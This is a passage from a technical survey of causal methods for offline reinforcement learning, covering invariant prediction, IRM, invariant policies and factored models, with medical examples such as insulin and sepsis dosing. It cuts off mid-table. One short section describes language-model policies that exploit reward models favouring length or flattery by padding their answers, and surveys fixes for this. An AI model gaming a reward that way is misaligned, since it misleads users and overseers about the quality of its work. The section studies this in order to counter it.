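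Someone who has only a fixed record can use neither option. Rewards offer some protection, because a Q-function can learn that failing to brake near a pedestrian is bad whether or not the light is on. But TD3+BC and IQL form their policies partly or wholly by imitating recorded actions, so a brake light among the inputs could cause errors in their policies too.

Later research on imitation has sought easier ways to get the same information. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) requires control only over each episode's starting state, and doesn't need an expert to question or a given causal graph. On two simple control tasks, its policy performed nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs had been removed by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look while they perform the task, and trains the policy to attend to the same places. It also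 improved OREO, an earlier method that randomly hides whole objects during training. Gaze can be recorded along with the demonstrations, so it suits a fixed dataset. But gaze is only a hint about causes. If a driver often glances at the dashboard, the policy would be trained to attend to the brake light there.

### Taking the graph from physics or physiology

Researchers can sometimes use scientific knowledge to specify the causal graph when they cannot infer it from the data. *Out of Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL via Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) assumes that the graph of physical relations is known, for example that force changes velocity and velocity changes position. Its method, MOOD-CRL, learns only the strength and form of each relation.

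The model is a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network that turns data into simple random noise and back, so it can compute the exact probability of any example. The graph determines which variables can influence each other inside the network. To predict a step, MOOD-CRL fills in the current state as a first guess at the next one and 0 as a guess at the reward. It converts this guess to the noise space, corrects it there with a second network and converts it back. A policy then trains in the simulation, which ends an episode when the model gives a step too low a probability, rather than penalizing the policy for unfamiliar states.

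In one test, the agent moves on a 15 by 15 grid, and the training data omit the top three rows. MOOD-CRL predicted moves in those rows much better than an ordinary network did. The causal graph probably contributed little, because a grid position is a single number and every model of the environment already predicts the next position from the current position and the action. MOOD-CRL more likely did better because it starts from the current position, so its network has to learn only the change.

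On four simulated robots, with data from the early stages of another agent's training, MOOD-CRL performed about as well as a learner that could practise in the real simulator, and it outperformed MOPO. However, an earlier version of *Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL* (Cho, How and Sun, 2024) reports that the same architecture without a causal graph was also competitive on all four, so much of the gain may come from the flow. The comparison also paired MOPO with policy-learning algorithms other than those offline studies usually use.

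The article does not test the effect of using a wrong graph, though some of its graphs may be wrong. For three of the robots, the MuJoCo hopper, walker and half-cheetah, a sparse graph of the direct physical relations omits real arrows if Zhu, Chen and colleagues are right that almost every variable affects every other between recorded observations. The rule for ending episodes is not a reliable safeguard, because the model computes the probabilities with the same graph and may assign a high probability to a wrong prediction.

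Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a causal graph to learn insulin doses for people with diabetes. The graph has 37 causal relations and comes from an established medical model of how the body processes glucose and insulin. They assume that all patients share the graph and differ only in the strength of its relations, which the method estimates for each patient.

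In simulations of ten adults, Yu and colleagues' method averaged a reward of 17.6 per step, compared with −428 for MOPO. But the simulator was the same glucose-insulin model, so the graph was correct by construction. They also used phone-app records from nine people with type 1 diabetes, and again reported much higher rewards for their method than for others. But at least one of the other methods was trained and scored inside the team's own learned model. If the graph omits something that matters to a patient, such as exercise or an infection, a test inside that model will not reveal the omission.

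Known causal graphs are most attractive in medicine and other fields where data are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems, describes causal methods as promising for such applications but not yet routine.

### When the graph is wrong

Some mistakes in the graph do more harm than others. In the regression, adding an unnecessary arrow from $S$ gives the ordinary model, which has an error of 0.457 under the new policy. Keeping $S$ and omitting $C$ gives an error of 1.81, which is worse than always predicting 0. That model's error in the record is only 0.018, so a little noise in the outcome would make the mistake hard to notice.

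If a method computes bounds instead of a single estimate, extra arrows in the causal graph can make the answer less precise without making it wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) computes bounds on a causal effect using two instruments. With the correct graph, the outermost limits were 0.01 and 0.41, so the effect was positive. Adding two unnecessary arrows from the instruments to the outcome widened the limits to −0.35 and 0.67. The wider range still contained the correct one, but it also included zero, so it no longer showed whether the action helps.

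Reversing an arrow in a causal graph does more harm than leaving its direction unspecified. *Use What You Know* (2026) tests a general model for estimating causal effects, outside reinforcement learning, that accepts a partly known graph. Its estimates quickly became much worse when some arrows were reversed, but worsened only gradually when the same arrows were left unspecified. The model cannot use the data to correct a reversed arrow when the data do not reveal the arrow's direction.

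*CausalGDP* (2026) avoids yes-or-no decisions about arrows. It learns a graph from offline data, converts each arrow into a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the corresponding input by that number. The masked model then guides a *diffusion policy*, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. If the method underrates a true cause, it weakens that input but doesn't necessarily remove it. The policy also continues to learn online, where new data can reveal mistakes. This correction isn't available when a policy has to be deployed after training on offline data alone.

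With hospital records, it is safer to keep doubtful inputs and remove only those that doctors are confident have no effect. Time order rules out many reversed arrows in the causal graph, but only if the recorded times are accurate. In hourly data, a fall in blood pressure and the drug given in response may appear in the same row. If the analyst treats the drug as the earlier event, the graph will show the drug causing the fall that prompted it.

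## Looking for relations that hold across several datasets

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments to separate causes from inputs that are merely correlated with them. Someone who has only recorded data cannot do this, but can sometimes use differences between hospitals, sites or periods to make the same distinction.

### What pooling hides

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of a program that has to tell cows from camels. In one country 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in another 90% do. If the two collections stay separate, we can see that the link between cows and grass varies, while cows have the same shape everywhere. Pooling and shuffling the pictures destroys this evidence and leaves green as a good predictor of cows.

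In this line of work, an *environment* is a group of records collected under the same conditions, such as one hospital in one year. A merged dataset should therefore include a column giving the origin of each record, even if the policy never takes it as an input.

### Testing every set of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure. It assumes that the environments may differ in any way except in how the outcome arises from its direct causes. *Invariant causal prediction* then works as follows:

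1. For every set of inputs, including the empty set, it fits the outcome to those inputs and tests whether the weights and the size of the remaining error are the same in all environments.
2. It keeps the sets that pass.
3. It reports the inputs that belong to all of these sets.

Suppose a drug raises blood pressure, higher blood pressure increases urine output, and all three are recorded in the same hourly row. In suitable units, the rise in blood pressure equals the dose plus noise of variance 1, and urine output equals the rise in blood pressure plus noise of variance 1. Doses have a variance of 1 at hospital A and 4 at hospital B. An analyst wants to know what causes the rise in blood pressure.

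| Inputs | Hospital A: weights; error variance | Hospital B: weights; error variance | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none; 2 | none; 5 | No |
| Dose | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | Yes |
| Urine output | 0.67; 0.67 | 0.83; 0.83 | No |
| Dose and urine output | 0.5 and 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5; 0.5 | Yes |

Two sets of inputs pass, and only the dose is in both, so the procedure reports the dose as a cause. A model chosen for the best fit to the pooled data would use both the dose and urine output, because adding urine output halves the error. At a third hospital, where diuretics raise the variance of the noise in urine output to 9, that model's squared error would be 2.5, compared with 1 for the dose alone.

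The procedure's guarantee has a short proof. If each test wrongly rejects a good set at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes with probability at least 95%. Whenever it passes, the intersection of all passing sets contains only true causes. The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the hospitals.

The procedure can satisfy the guarantee without finding any causes. If doses varied equally at both hospitals and only the urine measurements differed, the empty set would also pass, and the intersection would be empty. A single environment always gives an empty answer, apart from testing errors. With unlimited data, adding environments could reveal more causes and never fewer, but dividing the same records among more environments leaves fewer in each. Peters and colleagues also allow an analyst to split one dataset into environments, as long as the outcome does not affect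 the variable used for the split. The analyst could split by admission date, but not by length of stay, because a patient's response to treatment affects how long they stay.

The same pattern appears in real data from yeast experiments that Peters and colleagues analysed. The activity of one gene varied much more after researchers knocked out other genes. Once the analysis accounted for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

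The number of sets doubles with each added input, from 16,384 for 14 measurements to over a billion for 30. The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the inputs and the outcome, and that the mechanism producing the outcome is the same in every dataset. If nurses at one hospital respond faster to falling blood pressure, even the true causes may fail the test. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a published comment, praises the method's caution but suggests a softer approach where causal structure varies between datasets. It adds that analysts can rarely check the result of any causal discovery method using the data they have.

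### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that works on images and other inputs with no ready-made causal variables, and that allows the amount of noise in the outcome to differ between environments. In their example, a cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome is $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$, where the noise also has variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2=Y+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

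| Inputs | Weights when $\sigma^2=10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

The weight on $X_1$ alone is stable, but invariant causal prediction would reject even this set, because the remaining error has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. *Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, asks only that the best prediction stay the same. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the inputs, and a predictor $w$ on top of it, that solve

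$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The constraint requires that no environment would prefer a different predictor on top of the same representation. Because this problem is very hard to solve, the practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the number 1 and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

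$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

The penalty is zero if no environment could reduce its error by slightly scaling all the predictions up or down.

For a linear predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ in the example, the penalty vanishes when

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2=0$$

With one environment, a curve of weights satisfies this equation. If it must hold for two values of $\sigma^2$, both the bracket and $b^2$ must be zero, so $b=0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. Setting $a=0$ means always predicting 0, which gives a large error, so the remaining solution is $a=1$, the causal answer.

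The best-known test uses handwritten digits. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped, and each image is red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments, but in only 10% at test time. A rule based on the digit can be right 75% of the time in all three environments, while the accuracy of a rule based on colour drops from an average of 85% in training to 10% at test time. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 17% of the test images correctly, compared with 67% for one trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM).

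### Where the practical version breaks down

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear invariant predictor carries over to new environments if there are more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different training environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. The vasopressin study has 14 measurements and five hospitals, so it would have enough environments only if the representation kept at least 11 directions. They prove no such theorem for nonlinear models, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

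*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that, in a linear model, IRM can select a predictor that uses unstable features unless there are more environments than dimensions of those features. In nonlinear models, IRM can fail badly when the new data differ enough from the training data, which is the situation it was designed for.

More environments do not always help IRMv1. Suppose $Y$ and two inputs can each be +1 or −1. The first input agrees with $Y$ 90% of the time in every environment. The second agrees with $Y$ 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other.

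| Predictor | Weights on stable and unstable input | Average squared error in training | Squared error if the unstable input agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.594 and 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.845 |
| Lowest error with zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.625 and 0.331 | 0.268 | 0.765 |
| Stable input only | 0.8 and 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling a predictor's outputs would improve them. The predictor in the middle row is almost the same as the one from ordinary regression, but rescaling never improves it. It therefore has no penalty in any environment, whatever the unstable input's rate of agreement, and adding environments would not reveal the problem. A check that allowed any function of the prediction would. All three predictors would give the same answers if rounded to +1 or −1, but the unrounded numbers matter for a learner that compares the values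 of actions.

In this toy model, the loophole exists only if the stable input agrees with the outcome more than about 85% of the time, but in the coloured digits it agrees 75% of the time. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of IRMv1 on altered versions of the coloured-digit task, most clearly when colour is the stable input and the digit is not.

Other researchers have had trouble getting any benefit from IRM. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training on another coloured-digit task, under two ways of dividing the data into environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, released DomainBed, a collection of seven image benchmarks, with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* in 2020. On those benchmarks, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as IRM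 and other specialised methods.

Whether invariant risk minimization (IRM) improves on ordinary training depends partly on the kind of shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares the two methods on three versions of the coloured digits. In one, the relation between the complete image and the label is the same in every environment and only the mix of images changes, and neither method has a clear advantage. In the other two, a hidden common cause or an effect of the label makes that relation vary, and ordinary training is biased even with unlimited data. Policy shift with a fully recorded state is a shift of the first kind, so IRM is unlikely to help an offline learner with it.

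### Policies that rely only on stable inputs

Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, reach the same conclusion for decisions. They study *contextual bandits*, which have a single decision per case and no later states. Each case has recorded inputs $X$ and unrecorded variables $U$. The policy chooses an action $A$ based on $X$, and the reward depends on $X$, $U$ and $A$. Environments may differ in how $X$ and $U$ arise, but not in how the reward depends on $X$, $U$ and $A$. The goal is to find the policy whose average reward in its worst environment is highest.

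An input may predict the reward only because it reflects $U$, and it may reflect $U$ differently in another environment. This problem differs from hidden confounding of the logged actions. The logging policy saw only $X$, so the recorded effect of an action, given all of $X$, is correct within each environment.

Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs, and a patient's response depends on a recorded measurement $X_2$ and an unrecorded genetic trait $U$. The first drug yields an average reward of $X_2+U$ and the second yields $-(X_2+U)$. A laboratory marker $X_1$ equals $\gamma U$ plus noise, where $\gamma$ depends on the hospital. $X_2$, $U$ and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In a hospital where $\gamma=1$, the best policy is to give the first drug if $X_2+0.5X_1$ is positive.

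| Rule for giving the first drug | Reward, $\gamma=1$ | Reward, $\gamma=0.25$ | Reward, $\gamma=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_2>0$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $X_2+0.5X_1>0$ | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| $X_2+0.25X_1>0$ | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Ignoring the marker loses 0.18 where the marker works as it did in training and gains 0.47 where its meaning reverses. If the doctor knows that $\gamma$ is always between 0.25 and 1, dropping the marker is a mistake, because the rule that gives it a smaller weight does better across that whole range. Saengkyongam and colleagues list studying such compromises between stability and predictive power for policies as future work, and note that researchers have already studied them for prediction.

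Their formal definition uses the causal graph, with an extra node $e$ that has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. A set $S$ of inputs is *invariant* if, when the action depends only on inputs in $S$, knowing the environment adds no information about the reward beyond what $S$ provides. An *invariant policy* uses only such a set. Its average reward for given values of these inputs is then the same in any two environments $e$ and $f$:

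$$\mathbb E^{\pi,e}[R\mid X^S=x]=\mathbb E^{\pi,f}[R\mid X^S=x]$$

In the example, $\{X_2\}$ is invariant and any set with $X_1$ is not.

### Testing invariance with another policy's data

Nobody gives the learner the graph, so it has to test sets of inputs on the record. A direct test can go wrong because the logging policy may have used unstable inputs. If doctors looked at the marker, it influenced which drug each patient got. The recorded relation between $X_2$ and the reward then differs between hospitals, although it would be stable under a policy that ignores the marker. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore make the record resemble data from such a policy:

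1. They choose a test policy $\pi^S$ that depends only on the inputs in $S$, for example one that always takes the same action.
2. They give each record the weight $\pi^S(a\mid x^S)/\pi^0(a\mid x)$, where $\pi^0$ is the logging policy, and draw a smaller sample from each environment with the help of these weights.
3. They fit the reward to the inputs in $S$ on the combined sample and test whether the remaining errors have the same mean in every environment.
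4. For each set that passes, they learn the best policy that uses only that set. The final choice is the policy with the highest estimated reward.

If doctors gave a drug with probability 0.1 and the test policy gives it with probability 0.5, each record in which the drug was given counts five times as much as an average record. This reweighting works only where the data include the actions the test policy might take.

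The main theorem has two parts. If an invariant set exists, the best invariant policy does at least as well in every environment as always taking any single action. The information it uses therefore never does harm compared with ignoring the patient's data altogether. The second part is that no policy has a better worst case, which requires two further conditions:

- Every hidden variable directly affects the reward.
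- For every environment, there is another with the same distribution of recorded inputs in which the unstable inputs carry no information about the hidden variables.

The second condition makes the possible changes severe enough that relying on an unstable input cannot improve worst-case performance. Finding the invariant sets from data also requires assuming that whatever is invariant in the training environments is invariant everywhere. Data from five similar hospitals may not justify that assumption. Every environment must also contain the full range of recorded inputs, so the theorem does not cover kinds of patients missing from the record.

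Saengkyongam and colleagues also prove that if no relevant variable is hidden, ordinary learning on the pooled data with all inputs gives the best worst-case policy. The result assumes unlimited data and allows policies of any form. With little data or a restricted model, a learner can still depend on inputs that correlate with the outcome but don't cause it, as in the earlier regression with a near copy of the cause.

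### From simulations to warfarin doses

The simulation results matched the theory. With 10,000 cases, the policy that used only the stable input had a bounded worst-case loss in new environments. The policy that used both inputs did worse the more the new environments differed from the training ones. The test usually accepted the stable input, and it rejected other sets of inputs more often as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 81,000 cases. With the same total number of cases, six training environments gave more reliable results than two.

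Saengkyongam and colleagues then turned to warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely between people. They used records of 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents, and sorted the groups into four environments by the racial mix of their patients, as a stand-in for continent. The policy chose a low, medium or high dose for each patient. Since the correct dose is known for every patient, they could score any choice. They trained on three environments at a time and tested on the fourth.

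All methods did about equally well, including one that used every available input. This fits the theorem on pooling, since the records contain the important genetic factors, but the environments may also have been too similar for differences to show. A search for individual causes of the reward found none at the 5% level, perhaps because the inputs are strongly correlated. The results did suggest that at least one of race and the gene VKORC1 is a cause.

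The researchers then made the problem harder by removing the two genetic factors and adding an artificial input that reflected them differently in each environment. The invariant method now beat the alternatives in most of the four test environments. In one, it failed to exclude the artificial input, probably because that input varied too little across the three training environments.

### Sequences of decisions

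In sequential problems, the learner needs to find the causes of the reward and also the causes of those causes. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* with the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but later rewards also depend on how fast both are changing.

In a *block Markov decision process*, different environments share the same hidden states and transition rules but produce different observations of those states, as cameras at different angles would. Each observation must be enough to identify the hidden state. If the observations consist of separate variables, the method uses invariant causal prediction to find the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, until it finds no new ones. Because it runs repeated tests, it uses a stricter threshold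 for each.

For images, Zhang and colleagues train one network to extract features shared by all environments and another to extract features specific to each. The two sets of features together must predict the next image. They also train a third network to predict the environment from the shared features, and train the first network to make that prediction as hard as possible.

They tested this on a simulated running robot, with two background colours in training and two others in the test. The shared features gave a lower prediction error than the alternatives, and they found IRM "very brittle to tune". In a pole-balancing task, they added inputs equal to the true state multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. The new method lost less performance in the test environment than ordinary training or IRM. But this agent practised in its environments while it learned, so the result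 doesn't show how well the method learns from a fixed dataset.

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) adapts the approach to imitation from fixed demonstrations. The policy takes only the shared features as input, and these must also be statistically independent of the environment-specific ones. Training also penalises actions that the learned model predicts will lead to observations unlike the expert's, to keep small mistakes from compounding. On four simulated control tasks, the method did better in the unseen environments than the other methods tested.

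They also trained models to imitate doctors' decisions to put patients on a ventilator, using 2,000 records of intensive care stays for each environment. They added an artificial input to every record that matched the doctor's action 10% or 20% of the time in training and 80% in the test. Reversing this input gives the right action in 85% of training cases but 20% of test cases. The new method agreed with the doctors in 85.5% of test decisions, compared with 79.4% for the best existing method. Adding the IRM penalty raised the accuracy of plain imitation from 78.3% to 79.1% but lowered the best existing method's accuracy to 76.6%. These scores measure agreement with doctors, so they don't show whether patients would do better.

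Both methods make the shared features look alike in every environment, which can remove too much information. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the distribution of a true cause may differ between environments. If one hospital admits sicker patients, severity helps to reveal which hospital a record comes from, so training would push the network to discard some of the information about severity. Bica and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the causes have the same distribution in every environment, which may be true of two camera angles but is rarely true of two hospitals.

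### A report of near-total success

The 2025 survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports that a causal agent avoided 99.8% to 100% of the loss that a standard agent suffered under a shift. The task was again to balance a pole, but the researchers added eight inputs to the four that describe the cart and pole. The extra inputs carried information about the right action in training but were random noise in the test. Both agents learned online.

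| Pole | Causal agent: training, test | Standard agent: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500, 500 | 416, 15 |
| Long | 487, 487 | 460, 23 |
| Heavy | 346, 347 | 490, 14 |

The causal agent received only the four true inputs, so the experiment does not test whether an agent can find the causes. A standard agent given the same four inputs would be the same algorithm. The main measure also counts only the drop from training to test, so an agent that scored 15 in both would count as avoiding 100% of the loss. It therefore leaves out the causal agent's lower training score on the heavy pole, which was 144 points below the standard agent's. The experiment does show how badly a standard agent can fail when a shortcut disappears.

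Two of the survey's other comparisons have similar problems. In its offline study, the causal policy earned 65% more reward than the non-causal one on simulated decisions about doses, prices and advertising. Both policies imitated the same logged actions, but only the causal one received a noisy measurement of the hidden variable that determined the best action, so the study measures the value of that extra input. In another study, an agent inferred a hidden variable from the course of each episode and closed 101% of the gap between a standard agent and one that was given the variable. But its inference component had trained on the variable's true values, and the standard agent had no memory of earlier steps.

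### Reward models that count words

The same problem arises with the *reward models* used to train language models. A reward model learns from comparisons of one policy's answers and then scores another's. If the better answers in the comparisons also tended to be longer, the reward model may partly reward length, and the new policy can then raise its score by padding its answers.

This incentive can be strong. If the cause in the earlier regression is an answer's quality and the near copy is the answer's length, padding earns about 90% as much reward as a real improvement of the same size.

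*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model to give the same score when irrelevant features change, and reports less bias towards length and flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write additional training pairs. In some pairs the two answers differ in one quality that should matter, such as factual accuracy, while in others they differ mainly in irrelevant ways and count as ties. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

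Text is easier to experiment on than hospital records, because researchers can lengthen an answer and see how its score changes, but they can't rerun a patient's stay. However, a rewrite may change more than the length, and length is sometimes relevant. A proof that leaves out half its steps is shorter and worse, so a reward model that ignored everything associated with length would not penalize the missing steps.

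## Causal structure or more data for situations the record lacks

Relations that hold in several hospitals don't help much if the new policy leads to a combination of circumstances that none of the hospitals recorded. Researchers can fill such a gap by collecting more data, or by using knowledge of the environment's causal structure to predict the new combination from parts that the record contains.

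### Counting parts instead of combinations

Suppose a plant has five tanks, each with ten possible levels, and one control with four settings that acts on all of them. There are $10^5$ states and four actions, which makes 400,000 state-action cases. A model that treats every case as separate needs records of all of them. But if each tank's next level depends only on its own level and the setting, the transition rule is a product:

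$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{5}T_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a)$$

Each factor has $10\times 4=40$ cases, so there are only 200 local cases to learn. Every recorded step includes one local case for each tank. With levels and settings drawn at random, it would take about 230 steps to see every local case at least once and over five million to see every joint case.

Even if every recorded step starts with all five tanks at the same level, the record can include every local case, though it contains at most 40 of the 400,000 joint cases, or 0.01%. A policy that brings the tanks to different levels would then have an infinite concentrability coefficient, but a factored model could still predict the policy's effects.

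This works under two conditions. The tanks must be independent, given the setting, and the record must contain every local case that the new policy will produce. If no tank was ever full under the fourth setting, the other records don't show what happens in that case, and someone has to collect that data. The lopsided record also can't confirm that the tanks are independent. When all tanks start at the same level, tank 1's level predicts tank 2's next level as well as tank 2's own level does, so evidence of independence has to come from elsewhere, such as the plant's design.

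A known interaction adds few cases. Suppose tank 1, when full, overflows into tank 2. Tank 2's next level then also depends on whether tank 1 is full, which doubles tank 2's cases to 80 and raises the total to 240.

An accurate model needs many examples of each case. Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, prove a bound on how much data a factored model needs. If there are $k$ parts that can each take $c$ values at the next step, about $k^2c/\epsilon^2$ examples of every local case are enough to predict every next state to within an error of $\epsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The $k^2$ appears because the errors of the parts add up, so with five parts, each has to be accurate to within $\epsilon/5$. For the tanks, this comes to about $10{,}000/\epsilon^2$ steps if the record is spread evenly over the local cases. The corresponding figure for an unfactored model is $40\text{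 billion}/\epsilon^2$.

Few environments divide so neatly all the time. Two billiard balls, for example, affect each other's next state only when they collide. Pitis and colleagues therefore let the pattern of influences depend on the current state and action, and each pattern needs its own data. They put the number of possible patterns at $k2^k$, which is too low. Each of $k$ parts may or may not affect each of $k$ parts at the next step, so there are $2^{k^2}$ patterns, or about 33 million for five parts. The saving therefore depends on only a few of these patterns occurring, as when objects rarely touch.

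Independence over one step also does not carry over to the Q-function. The balls may move separately now, but the best shot depends on where all of them are, because they may collide later. A Q-function trained directly on the record may therefore gain little from the structure. Pitis and colleagues instead use the structure to make new training data.

### Swapping parts between recorded steps

The simplest version is *counterfactual data augmentation*, or CoDA, from Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. It works as follows:

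1. It takes two recorded steps and computes a *mask* for each, which lists the parts of the state and action that affect each part of the next state.
2. It uses the masks to divide each step into groups that don't affect one another, and picks a group that stands apart in both steps.
3. It copies the first step, but replaces that group's state, action and next state with those from the second.
4. It computes the mask for the new combination and keeps the result only if the group still stands apart.

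If a red ball rolls freely in one recording and a blue ball rolls freely in another, CoDA can build a step in which both roll. The last check discards the combination if the balls would collide, because neither recording shows what happens in a collision.

CoDA can build up to a billion combinations from 1,000 recorded steps that all divide into the same three groups. These combinations still contain only 1,000 examples of how each group behaves, so they are less informative than a billion recorded steps would be. The groups must also follow the same rules in the recordings being combined. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. The floor and the movement look independent within either room, but a slide recorded on ice would be wrong if copied into the dry room. The new steps need rewards too, so the reward function has to be known or learned.

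Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA offline on a version of Pong, with the two paddles and the ball as the parts. They compared it with MBPO, which generates extra steps from an ordinary learned model. The table shows the average success of the same learning algorithm, TD3, over ten random seeds.

| Recorded steps | Record only | With MBPO steps | With swapped steps, 1 per recorded step | With swapped steps, 3 per recorded step |
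|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

Swapping raised the score about as much as doubling the amount of recorded data. With 50,000 recorded steps, swapping gave a score of 66.6, compared with 63.0 for 100,000 steps without it. This favours using causal structure when data are scarce. But the advantage of swapping shrank from about 31 points with 25,000 steps to at most 10 with 250,000, so more data of the same kind could partly replace it.

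The mask in this experiment came from a neural network that had learned to predict the next state and whose internal connections showed which parts of the state it used. The same kind of network predicted the next state too poorly to serve as a model of the game. In a separate online test with bouncing objects, the learned mask also helped, though less than the correct one, while training on the network's own predictions went badly. Learning whether two things interact seems to be easier than learning exactly what they will do.

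### Building new combinations with a model

CoDA would not help with the tanks, because the shared control connects them all into one group. MoCoDA, the later method, can handle such overlaps because it uses a model in addition to recorded pieces:

1. It generates new states and actions. The direct causes of each part are distributed as they are in the record, but otherwise combine freely.
2. It predicts the next state with a model in which each part depends only on its direct causes.
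3. It computes the rewards and trains an offline algorithm on the new steps, with or without the recorded ones.

This is compatible with methods that stay close to the data. TD3+BC, for example, still imitates the actions in its training set, but that set now covers more situations.

Combining parts freely can make useful cases very rare. If each of five parts has the right value in a tenth of the record, only one in 100,000 generated steps will have all five right. Pitis and colleagues therefore also tried versions that even out the generated data or concentrate it on states that matter for the task.

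In the hardest test, a simulated robot arm uses a hook to sweep two boxes to one side of a table. In every recorded episode the robot swept exactly one box and left the other in the middle, so no episode reaches the goal. The results table gives success rates averaged over three seeds.

| Training data | BCQ | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| New combinations, factored model | 20.7% | 38.7% |
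| New combinations, evened out over box positions, factored model | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| New combinations, unfactored model | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| New combinations, evened out, unfactored model | 15.3% | 26.0% |

Evening out the data helped a great deal with the factored model but little with the unfactored one. This is strong evidence for explicit structure, because ordinary offline algorithms almost never succeeded on the record alone. However, Pitis and colleagues supplied the correct mask and specified that the positions of the boxes mattered. They also did not test how many recordings of a robot sweeping both boxes would have achieved the same result.

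### Treatments given together

Structure can also reduce the number of actions that need coverage. In intensive care, an action is often a combination of treatments, and many combinations are rare. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write the Q-function as a sum with one term for each of $D$ treatments:

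$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}q_d(s,a_d)$$

With five dose levels each of fluids and vasopressors, a network that values each treatment separately and adds the values needs 10 outputs instead of 25. The sum is exact if the patient's condition behaves like separate processes, each with its own treatment, whose rewards add up, and if the policy chooses each treatment by looking only at its own process. Nobody has to know how the condition divides into these processes. Tang and colleagues also show that the sum can be exact when these assumptions fail, though no one can check this without knowing the environment.

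They tested the idea in a sepsis simulator with antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The conditions held only in part, because antibiotics and vasopressors both affected blood pressure. With random logged treatments and fewer than 5,000 episodes, the factored method did consistently better than a method that treated each of the eight combinations as a separate action. With more episodes, the method with separate actions eventually overtook it, because extra data reduces random error but not the error from a wrong assumption. The factored method had a larger advantage in small datasets where the logging policy rarely chose the best combination.

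Tang and colleagues then used records of 19,287 real patients with sepsis. An ordinary version of BCQ almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluids in four hours, while the factored version did so more often, as doctors do. The factored version's estimated score was 91.6 (standard error 2.1), compared with 90.3 for the doctors. That difference is too small to show that patients would do better with its recommendations, and agreeing with doctors about fluids doesn't show it either.

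### When an interaction is missed

A sum of separate effects can be badly wrong if treatments work against each other. Suppose drugs A and B each improve a patient's score by 1, but together improve it by only 0.5. We fit a sum of the two drugs' separate effects to records of patients who took neither drug, one or both.

| Treatment | True benefit | Estimate if all four groups are equally common | Estimate if nobody received both |
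|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
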